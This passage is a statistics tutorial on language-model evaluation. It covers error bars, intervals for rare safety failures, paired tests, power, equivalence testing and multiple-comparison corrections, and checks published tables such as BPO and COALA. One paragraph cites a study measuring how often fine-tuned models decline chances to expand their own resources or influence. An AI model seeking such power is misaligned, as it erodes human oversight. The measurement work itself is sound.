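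Two models with the same average reward can have item scores with very different spreads. To compare those spreads, an author should use the item scores themselves. According to GraphPad's table, 500 values are enough to estimate an SD to within about 7% either way if the scores are roughly normal.

Authors also read too much into small SDs from repeated runs. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models remember to act on an instruction later. To check the effect of random sampling in the model's answers, it ran GPT-4.1 three times on 260 prompts, found an average of 60.5% with an SD of 1.0 points, and concluded that the evaluation was robust. Three runs are too few to estimate the SD precisely. Its 95% interval is 0.5 to 6.3 points, although the binomial formula rules out anything above 3.0. That formula supports the paper's conclusion better than the three runs do, because it shows that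 random sampling can't produce an SD above 1.4 points on the full set of 1,265 prompts, whatever the score.

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) goes further, inferring from low SDs that its benchmark would give stable results even if it were much smaller. It ran two models three times each and scored them on random subsets of half to all of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an SD of 0.01 on half the questions and 0.02 on all of them. Using fewer questions should make a score less stable, so the lower SD on half the questions reflects noise in the SDs, and perhaps rounding. The subsets also overlapped heavily, and a model's scores on overlapping sets of questions will look similar even if a new set would give a different result.

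### Why better scores tend to have smaller SDs

The expected subset SD of a win rate or a safety rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $m$ is the number of items in each subset, so it shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 100%.

| True rate | Expected subset SD, 200 prompts | Expected subset SD, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Sampling variation shrinks as a safety rate approaches 100%, which fully explains why the standard deviation in 99.0 ± 0.7 is one-fifth of that in 60.0 ± 3.5. Papers that present a new method as both better and more consistent may therefore be counting one improvement twice.

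*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) checks for this problem in a ranking of benchmarks by how much their scores vary between training seeds. It separates variation due to a model's accuracy from variation due to close calls, where a small change in the model's probabilities switches its answer. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, it traces the remaining noise to wrong options deliberately made similar to the right one.

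Readers of a win-rate table can more simply divide the reported SD by the expected one. With three random subsets, 95% of splits give a ratio between 0.16 and 1.9, and with five, between 0.35 and 1.7, so a ratio within the relevant range needs no explanation beyond chance.

### What one answer can do

With 50 prompts per subset, each answer changes a subset's win rate by 2 percentage points. If a model wins 31, 31 and 32 times in three subsets, the table entry is 62.7 ± 1.2. That is the smallest nonzero SD possible with three subsets of this size, and a single changed verdict could reduce it to zero or raise it to 2.0.

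Short mathematics tests have the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each, changing only the seed. Two of the tests were competitions with 30 and 40 questions, where one answer was worth 3.3 and 2.5 points. The paper reports SDs of 5 to 15 points across seeds and says the problem is especially severe on these two tests. It warns that one or two extra correct answers can change the ranking of models.

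### Failures too rare to appear

Safety tests often look for behaviour that is rare by design. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of prompts, and a study tests it on three subsets of 100 prompts each. The chance of no failures is $0.995^{300}$, or 22%, and the table entry is then "0.0 ± 0.0", the same as for a model that never fails. There is also a 3% chance of exactly one failure in each subset, which gives "1.0 ± 0.0", twice the true rate with no apparent uncertainty.

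Zero failures in 300 prompts is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would have no failures in 300 prompts about 5% of the time. The normal approximation doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate, so the standard error is zero when there are no failures. Bootstrapping the scores doesn't help either, because every resample will also contain no failures.

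The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate $p$. It keeps every $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. For zero failures this reduces to $p \le 1.96^2/(n + 1.96^2)$, which is 1.3% when $n = 300$. A simple Bayesian interval gives almost the same answer. It treats every rate as equally likely before the test, and after $s$ failures in $n$ prompts it takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. Both methods work equally well for successes.

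| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0.01% to 1.2% |
| 49 safe answers in 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 89.6% to 99.5% |
| 62 wins in 100 | 52.5% to 71.5% | 52.2% to 70.9% | 52.2% to 70.9% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using the normal approximation for small language-model evaluations. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a roughly normal mean only for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of scores for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also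 contained it too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well.

The shortfall at 100 questions depends a good deal on the range of rates in the simulation. If the true rate is 60%, the normal interval has 94.8% coverage by a direct binomial calculation, which is fine. If the true rate is 98%, coverage is only about 87%, mostly because the model often gets every question right and the interval shrinks to zero width. So the problem is much more serious for safety rates than for typical win rates. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is often adequate, and deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which it becomes safe. They still recommend the alternatives, which they consider just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. This seems right, since both take only a line or two of Python.

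These intervals need only the total count, so an author with three subsets of 100 prompts should pool them and report one interval for all 300.

### When are small subsets enough?

Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) argue on statistical grounds in *SPATIALAB* that small subsets suffice. Their benchmark has 1,400 questions about spatial relations in images, divided into 30 subcategories of at least 25 questions each. To check that the subcategories were large enough, they took three runs of each of two models and compared accuracy on random subsets of 20 and 25 questions. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. The $p$-value never fell below 0.05 in 1,000 repetitions, for both models and both question formats. They concluded that results on small subsets were statistically indistinguishable from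 results on the full set.

No data could have produced a different outcome, because the test as described has only three pairs, one for each run. Even if there is no real difference, all three pairs will differ in the same direction a quarter of the time, just as three tossed coins will all match. GraphPad's *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value* therefore gives 0.25 as the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value for three pairs. The normal approximation in the SPATIALAB appendix can go lower, but only to 0.11. Repeating the test 1,000 times does not lower that limit.

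The paper also compared 20 with 25 but compared neither with the full set. It is unclear what these numbers count, because the text describes sampling within each subcategory while the formula averages over subcategories.

A test with more pairs could have detected a difference, but not finding one would still be weak evidence that the subsets were large enough. GraphPad warns that a large $p$-value does not show that two values are the same. A model that answers 13 of 25 questions correctly has a 95% Wilson interval from 33% to 70%. If its true accuracy were 60% on one kind of question and 40% on another, an ordinary test with 25 questions of each kind would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Wasi and colleagues nevertheless use their result to defend fine-grained comparisons between subcategories.

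An author could decide how precise the score needs to be and calculate the number of questions from that. An interval of 5 points either way around a score of 50% takes about 385 questions. An author could also take a large completed test and check how often a smaller one would have given the wrong result.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines methods meant to help models answer questions about long videos. Two comparisons showed gains of 3.5 and 6.5 points on the first 200 questions, but 1.2 and 1.7 points on all 900. The study then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the 900 results. The first gain changed sign in 36% of the subsets and the second in 32%. The first gain was statistically significant in only 2.8% of them.

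Much smaller subsets can be enough when the effect is large. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model write principles that explain a set of human preferences, then gave those principles to an AI judge. In one experiment they reversed the preferences, so that a judge without principles would usually be wrong. They tested on 65 preference pairs at a time, with six random seeds. The judge with principles agreed with the reversed preferences 66% of the time, and the judge without them 27%. When they repeated the experiment with 324 test pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. These shifts of 5 and 7 points reduced the gap from 39 points to 27, but shifts of that size would reverse the result of many comparisons between preference-training methods.

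## Testing the difference between two methods on the same prompts

In the 600-prompt example, method A won 62% of its comparisons and method B won 58%. To judge whether that 4-point gap is more than noise, a reader needs the standard error of the difference, which neither method's "±" gives. It depends on how often the two models win and lose on the same prompts, so an author has to calculate it from both methods' scores on each prompt.

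### Why overlapping ranges prove little

Many readers compare two methods by checking whether their "±" ranges overlap. In the table, the entries are 62.0 ± 3.0 and 58.0 ± 1.0, so the ranges just touch at 59%. If the same answers were shuffled into subsets again, the SDs would more likely be near 3.4 and 3.5, and the ranges would overlap by about 3 points. Because the result depends on the shuffle, this check can't test whether the methods differ.

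Confidence intervals calculated from the item scores don't depend on the shuffle, but comparing them by eye is still unreliable. When the errors in two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, or 1.4 times either standard error if the two are equal. In that case, two 95% intervals overlap until the gap between the scores is twice the half-width of one interval, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when the gap is 1.4 half-widths. Bars of one standard error can lead to the opposite mistake, because they can be separate when the difference isn't significant. They stop overlapping at a gap that corresponds to a p-value of 0.16.

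*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* (Nicholls, 2016) describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists who looked at charts of this kind took overlapping error bars to mean that two methods were statistically equivalent. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the same belief among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

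Two rules from Nicholls hold for 95% intervals, however strongly the scores are correlated. The difference is significant if the intervals don't overlap, and not significant if one lies entirely inside the other. A's interval runs from 58% to 66% and B's from 54% to 62%, so neither rule applies, as will often happen in close comparisons between preference-training methods. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* recommends that authors interested in the difference show its confidence interval.

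### One gap, three tests

An author with the scores of both models could test the 4-point gap in any of these ways:

| Test | What goes into it | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Two win rates and the number of prompts | 2.8 | −1.5 to 9.5 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Paired by subset | Three differences between subset means | 1.2 | −1.0 to 9.0 | 0.07 | 25% |
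| Paired by prompt | 600 differences between item scores | 1.8 | 0.4 to 7.6 | 0.03 | 59% |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the methods were equally good. Power is the chance that a new test with 600 prompts would give $p < 0.05$ if A's true lead were 4 points and the models disagreed on 20% of prompts.

The unpaired test combines the two standard errors of 2.0 as if A and B had answered different prompts. This is correct when the prompts do differ, and it is often the only test a reader can run from published figures. Here, A and B answered the same prompts, so an unusually hard set lowers both win rates and may leave the difference between them almost unchanged. The unpaired formula counts the variation from prompt selection twice, once for each method, although most of it cancels in the difference.

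Comparing the methods subset by subset removes the variation they share from being tested on the same prompts. B trails A by 2, 4 and 6 points on the three subsets, which gives a mean of 4, an SD of 2 and a standard error of $2/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.15. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives $t = 3.46$. That would be very strong evidence with hundreds of differences, but three differences leave only 2 degrees of freedom, so the 5% significance threshold is 4.30 and $p = 0.07$. The SD of 2 is also low by chance. A random split should give subset differences an SD of about 3.1, and then $t$ would be 2.2 and $p$ would be 0.16.

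Averaging the item scores into three numbers doesn't change the estimate or its true standard error, but it discards most of the information about how large that standard error is, so the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.30. Using twelve subsets of 50 prompts would raise the power to about 52%, compared with 59% when testing the item scores directly.

None of these tests accounts for the chance that a second training run of A or B would score differently. An author who tests many pairs of methods also needs a stricter significance threshold.

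### Counting only the disagreements

When every item score is 1 or 0, the test by prompt comes down to four counts:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 300 | 72 |
| A loses | 48 | 180 |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a test to such tables that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The 480 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 120 would be as likely to favour A as B, so the question is whether 72 heads in 120 tosses is plausible for a fair coin:

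$$z = \frac{72 - 48}{\sqrt{72 + 48}} = 2.19, \qquad p = 0.028$$

Software may print a slightly different p-value because the test has other versions. The exact version uses the binomial distribution and gives 0.035. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.029. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave false positives only 2% of the time on average, which makes it less able to detect real differences. The false positive rate of the version with $z$ sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%. They recommend either that version or mid-p.

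Kübler and colleagues compared language models with versions of the same models that store some numbers at lower precision to reduce running costs. One such version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.79 points lower than the original on 25,282 test items. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.44 for that difference, which would leave the result in doubt. The paired standard error was 0.19, and the p-value was 0.00002.

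They also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, with $p = 0.025$. The test was one-sided because they were looking only for losses. A two-sided test would give $p = 0.05$, which is on the significance threshold. Comparisons of preference-training methods should normally be two-sided, since either method might be better.

A high rate of disagreement does not by itself show that one model is worse. Two of the cheaper versions disagreed with the original 8-billion-parameter model on 8.7% and 9.0% of items. The first had lost no measurable accuracy, while the second had lost 0.79 points. Rounding errors changed 1.3% of the original model's scores even when it was rerun unchanged.

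### How much pairing gains

Miller gives a paired standard error that works for any kind of item score. Let $d_i$ be A's score minus B's on prompt $i$, and $\bar d$ the average difference. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If $r$ is zero, this is the unpaired formula. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction $r$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it and is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but that is unlikely for two models that find roughly the same prompts hard.

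The correlation between A's and B's scores is 0.59. They disagree on 20% of prompts, whereas two models with the same win rates and unrelated scores would disagree on 48%. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,450 prompts for each model to be as precise as the paired one with 600. Miller encourages authors to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Readers can't work out any of these from two separate win rates.

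*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports measurements from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of the difference was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. At a win rate of 60%, this would mean disagreement on about 24% of prompts, so the example of A and B is realistic, though slightly favourable.

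The paper calculates that when models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points for $p < 0.05$, and a paired one needs 8. Combining pairing with averaging over several answers to each problem lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. In another example, two training methods started from the same model and were compared on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. Pairing put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the scores of five successive versions of each model raised that to 3.5.

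The gain is smaller on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, because two models that are guessing have nearly independent scores. All the measurements come from tests with correct answers, so win rates might behave differently. For example, an inconsistent judge would weaken the correlation between two models' scores. Authors can check this by calculating $r$ from their own item scores.

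### Reward scores and the paired bootstrap

McNemar's test doesn't apply to average rewards, but the paired standard error does. So does the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 600 prompts at random from the 600 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take the scores of both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the two averages.
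4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the two scores together in step 2 is essential because drawing prompts separately for each model would give the wider, unpaired interval. For wins and losses, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the bootstrap agrees closely with both the variance formula and the sign test (also called McNemar's test). The bootstrap is therefore mainly useful for statistics such as a median reward.

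OPT-350M's average reward on harmful prompts fell by 0.08. If the study had used 600 prompts and the differences on individual prompts had an SD of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.06, and the 95% interval for the change would run from −0.20 to +0.04. Readers can't calculate the actual interval from the two published averages, because the study doesn't report the SD of those differences.

An author could also count the prompts on which A's reward is higher and apply McNemar's test to the counts, but this ignores the size of the differences. Kübler and colleagues found a permutation test more effective for such scores. In its usual paired form, the author swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen prompts, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

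### How many prompts does a comparison need?

To have 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power. For wins and losses, the variance of a paired difference is $D - \delta^2$, where $D$ is the share of prompts on which the models disagree and $\delta$ is the true gap. The number of prompts needed is then

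$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| Disagreement rate | Prompts to detect a 4-point gap | Prompts to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,950 |
| 20% | 970 | 3,900 |
| 30% | 1,460 | 5,900 |
| 48% (unrelated scores) | 2,350 | 9,400 |

Halving the gap between the two methods quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. The disagreement rate matters almost as much, and an author can estimate it from a small pilot test. More disagreement makes a gap of a given size harder to detect, because the extra disagreements must split evenly between the methods and so add only noise.

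The formula also gives the gap an existing test can detect. At 20% disagreement, AlpacaEval's 805 questions give 80% power to detect a gap of about 4.4 points, and 200 prompts give the same power for a gap of about 8.7. With 600 prompts, an observed gap must be at least 3.6 points to be significant. If A's true lead were 2 points, any significant result in A's favour would overstate it by at least 1.6 points.

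Miller gives a more general version of this formula, in which the variance depends on how many answers each model gives per question. In the main worked example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, the calculation uses a variance of 1/9, when a correlation of 0.5 should halve the variance from 1/6 to 1/12. The correct answer is about 730 questions. The recommendation of 1,000 is still sensible, and for wins and losses it is if anything too low, as the table shows.

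### Differences too small to matter

Nicholls points out that no two methods give identical results, so with enough data an author can always find a significant difference. If two methods disagreed on 20% of 100,000 prompts, a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be significant. Whether that gap matters depends on its consequences. Few developers would switch methods to gain 0.3 points of win rate, but the same increase in harmful answers could be serious for a model with millions of users.

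Since a non-significant gap does not show that two methods are equally good, researchers who want to claim "no meaningful difference" need an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. The author first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, $\Delta$. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference of $-\Delta$ or lower, and another whether they rule out $+\Delta$ or higher:

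$$\frac{\bar d + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} \ge 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar d - \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} \le -1.645$$

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level.) Combined with an ordinary significance test, this gives four possible outcomes. The table uses a $\Delta$ of 3 points and 20% disagreement:

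| Prompts | Observed gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.0 | 0.4 to 7.6 | 1.0 to 7.0 | Different; may or may not matter |
| 600 | 0.5 | −3.1 to 4.1 | −2.5 to 3.5 | Undetermined |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No meaningful difference |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | 0.3 to 2.7 | Different, but too little to matter |

With 600 prompts, a measured gap of half a point is compatible with a lead for A of more than 3 points, so we can't conclude that the two methods are tied.

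*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned models on medical advice and measured how often they declined chances to expand their own resources or influence. A Qwen model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful scored 1.2 points lower than one trained only on correct advice. A Llama model trained on correct advice scored 2.2 points lower than before training. Neither difference was significant. The 90% interval for Qwen ran from −2.9 to +0.9, well within Kaplan's reference range of ±5 points. For Llama it ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so a meaningful drop was still possible.

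The interval for the Qwen result does not account for variation between the servers that ran the models, which was up to about 3 points. It also applies only when the model reasons before answering; with reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points.

Kaplan did not fix the 5-point range before the measurements. This would normally be a weakness, because an author who already knows the interval can choose a $\Delta$ that just contains it. Kaplan addresses this by reporting the smallest range that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own standard. When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This suits preference training less well, because a study with few prompts can reliably detect only large effects, so the range counted as "no difference" would be wide.

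Authors who claim that a method improves safety without reducing helpfulness need only one of the two tests, the one that rules out a loss of $\Delta$ or more. The same applies to the OPT-350M study, which called the lower reward score "competitive". With the SD assumed above, the 90% interval for the change would run from −0.18 to +0.02. That would support the claim if the smallest loss that mattered were 0.2, but not if it were 0.1.

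Showing that two methods are equivalent within some margin takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of that size. If the methods disagree on 20% of prompts, an author needs about 4,300 prompts for 80% power to show that two equally good methods are within 2 points of each other. With 600 prompts, the smallest margin that gives this power is about 5.3 points.

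## Reading a published table that compares several methods

Authors rarely publish the per-item scores needed for a paired test, so most readers have to judge a comparison from the means, the "±" figures and the number of prompts. These are often enough to show that a large gap is more than noise from the choice of prompts, but seldom enough to show whether a small gap is.

### Recovering the standard error

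1. Find out what the authors varied. The caption may say, and if not, an appendix often does.
2. Recompute the standard error from the win rate $p$ and the number of prompts, as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.
3. Divide the printed figure by the recomputed one.
4. Work out the standard error of the difference between two methods for several possible correlations, and see whether the conclusion changes.

The ratio from step 3 usually identifies the printed figure:

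| Ratio | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 1 or slightly less | Standard error across prompts |
| About 1.6 or 2.0 | Half-width of a 90% or 95% interval |
| Around $\sqrt{K}$, but very different from row to row | SD across $K$ random subsets |
| Far below 1 | Spread across repeats on the same prompts |

A reader needs several rows to tell whether the ± figures are SDs across subsets or confidence intervals. KTO's 72.9% ± 5.3 is a 90% interval, but its ratio of 1.74 is almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$, so it looks like an SD across three subsets. A real SD across three subsets could give any ratio from about 0.3 to 3.3.

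The formula in step 2 also gives an upper bound. If every score lies between 0 and 1, then $s_i^2 \le s_i$, so the variance can't exceed $p(1-p)$. A printed standard error above the bound means someone made a mistake or used fewer prompts than stated.

### Eleven methods on AlpacaEval 2

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* introduces BPO, a family of loss functions that includes DPO as a special case. Its appendix compares eleven versions of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with a column headed "STD". Four of the rows are enough to check what the column contains:

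| Method | Win rate | Printed "STD" | Recomputed standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | 20.9% | 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| SimPO | 20.8% | 1.2 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 12.5% | 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| SFT only | 6.2% | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.29 |

The seven rows left out here have ratios from 0.84 to 0.90. Subset SDs would be larger on average (about 2.5 points for BPO with three subsets) and far less regular, so the column must contain standard errors. The documentation for *AlpacaEval* confirms this by defining the figure as the standard error of the win rate over the benchmark's instructions. It also explains why the ratios are slightly below 1. Version 2.0 uses the judge's token probabilities to give each answer a fractional score, which lowers the variance. The first version used plain verdicts, and its printed standard error for the model Claude, which had a win rate of 88.4%, was 1.1,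 close to the 1.13 that the formula gives.

The SFT row's standard error of 1.1 is above the ceiling. With a win rate of 6.2%, it would require a test of no more than about 530 prompts, so it is either a misprint or the result of a smaller test. The same figure appears in *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the SimPO method, and the BPO table copies all ten of its baseline rows from that paper. *SimPO* calls its error figures "reasonable" and reports no significant outliers or instability. But the SFT figure is an outlier, and the others could hardly have looked unstable, since the win rate and the number of prompts largely determine them.

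To compare two methods, a reader needs the correlation between their scores, which the table doesn't give. But the standard error of the difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors, and it equals that sum when the correlation is −1.

| Assumed correlation | BPO minus DPO (gap 8.4), 95% interval | BPO minus SimPO (gap 0.1), 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (worst case) | 3.9 to 12.9 | −4.8 to 5.0 |
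| 0 | 5.2 to 11.6 | −3.4 to 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 to 10.7 | −2.4 to 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 to 9.6 | −1.0 to 1.2 |

BPO's 8.4-point lead over DPO is much larger than the noise, whatever the correlation, but its lead over SimPO amounts to less than one extra win across 805 prompts. The comparison with SimPO matters more for judging the new loss, because this version of BPO builds on SimPO. SimPO alone beats DPO by 8.3 points, so almost none of BPO's lead over DPO comes from what BPO adds.

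BPO has a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO, 23.7% against 21.4%, but the table has no error figure for that column. If the standard errors were about the same as those for the raw win rate, a gap of 2.3 points would be significant only if the correlation between the two models were above roughly 0.56. Typical correlations between models are close to that, so the table is not enough to tell whether the gap is significant.

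A paired test could settle whether two methods differ, but it needs scores for individual prompts, which copied summary rows don't contain. The AlpacaEval software saves every verdict, so anyone with the files for both models could run the test. Copied results may also come from different training or evaluation settings, which standard errors don't account for. The BPO paper used SimPO's decoding settings and evaluation configuration, which removes some of these differences, but training settings can still differ. In another experiment, the BPO paper applied BPO directly to DPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose from the copied 15.1% to 19.1%. That experiment used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 8e-7. The SimPO paper had trained its DPO baseline with a batch size of 128 and searched four learning rates, none of them 8e-7. Some of the 4-point gain may therefore come from the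 settings rather than the loss.

### When raters choose among several methods

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) presents COALA, a method that trains a small network on top of a frozen language model. The paper uses "±" in two ways. In the AlpacaEval 2 results, one COALA model has a raw win rate of 38.20 ± 0.11, where 0.11 is the SD over three runs. The choice of prompts alone would give a standard error of about 1.7 on 805 prompts, so 0.11 is a small part of the uncertainty. In the human study, COALA's share is 39.1% ± 9.2. Here 9.2 is 1.96 times the recomputed standard error of 4.7, so the range is a 95% interval, as stated in the appendix.

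In the human study, 107 volunteers answered 25 multiple-choice questions for each of two tasks. On each question they chose the best of four answers, written by versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with COALA, DPO, ORPO (another preference-training method) and SFT alone. For educational questions, they chose the COALA answer 39.1% of the time, DPO 28.8%, ORPO 15.5% and SFT alone 16.6%.

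These shares compete with each other, because a rater who picks COALA's answer can't also pick DPO's. The two shares therefore have a negative covariance, $-p_1p_2/n$, and the standard error of their difference is larger than for independent results:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + 2p_1p_2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

For COALA and DPO this is

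$$\sqrt{\frac{0.391 + 0.288 - 0.103^2}{107}} = 0.079$$

The lead of 10.3 points has a standard error of 7.9, a 95% interval from −5.2 to 25.8 and a p-value of 0.19. Treating the shares as independent would understate the standard error as 6.4.

Feng and Pilanci call COALA's win rates "statistically distinct from the baselines" because COALA's interval starts at 29.9%, above the top of the intervals for SFT (23.7%) and ORPO (22.3%). That comparison is valid for those two, but it leaves out DPO, the strongest baseline, whose interval reaches 37.4%. On the second task, choosing the most positive film review, COALA led DPO by 42.7% to 24.8%. The standard error of that difference is 7.8 points and the p-value is 0.02, so the evidence that COALA beats DPO is stronger for film reviews than for educational questions.

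All these figures use $n = 107$, the number of raters, as the paper does. The study collected 2,675 choices per task, but choices by one rater or on one question aren't independent, so using 2,675 would make the standard errors too small. Using 107 isn't clearly right either, because results varied a lot between questions. On the seven educational questions whose results appear in the appendix, COALA's share ranges from 30.8% to 65.4% and averages 54%. If the overall shares are plain averages over the 25 questions, COALA must have averaged about 33% on the other 18, against about 31% for DPO.

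Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, report a similar result more cautiously. They trained one model on SFT data written by experts in Islamic ethics, and another on the same data plus DPO preference pairs. Three experts compared the two models' answers to 150 prompts. They preferred the SFT+DPO model in 28.0% of judgments and the SFT model in 20.9%. In the rest, the two answers tied or both failed.

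The 450 judgments are not independent, because each prompt contributed three judgments of the same two answers. Treating them as independent would make the improvement significant, since the counts are 126 and 94, which gives $z = (126 - 94)/\sqrt{220} = 2.16$ and $p = 0.03$. Sencar and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each prompt and tested the prompts that had a winner. Their one-sided test gave $p = 0.166$, and a two-sided p-value would be about twice as large. They call the improvement "directional but statistically inconclusive". That description also fits COALA's lead over DPO on educational questions.

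The study also shows that comparing two methods through a common opponent can mislead. The direct comparison leans toward the SFT+DPO model over the SFT model. Against a baseline without the new data, however, the SFT model won 51.3% of judgments and the SFT+DPO model won 45.8%. A reader with only those two figures would conclude that the preference data made the model worse.

### Correcting for several comparisons

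At a 5% significance level, one test in twenty gives a false positive on average when no real differences exist. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps this chance at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. The author sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, where $k$ is the number of tests. At the first failure, the author stops and counts that result and all later ones as not significant. COALA's six comparisons in the human study, with p-values from the formula above, show the difference:

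| COALA compared with | Lead in points | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, film reviews | 30.3 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| ORPO, educational | 23.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |
| SFT, educational | 22.5 | 0.0011 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| ORPO, film reviews | 22.6 | 0.0021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| DPO, film reviews | 17.9 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| DPO, educational | 10.3 | 0.19 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

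COALA's lead over DPO on film reviews is significant with the Holm correction but not with Bonferroni. When all the p-values are available, there is little reason to use Bonferroni except to check one result quickly. BPO's lead over DPO is large enough that it would remain significant after correcting for all 55 pairs in its table, even with the worst-case correlation.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of all six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of 2,000 repeats. Independent tests would have done so in 26%, but these tests were correlated because they shared models and questions. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

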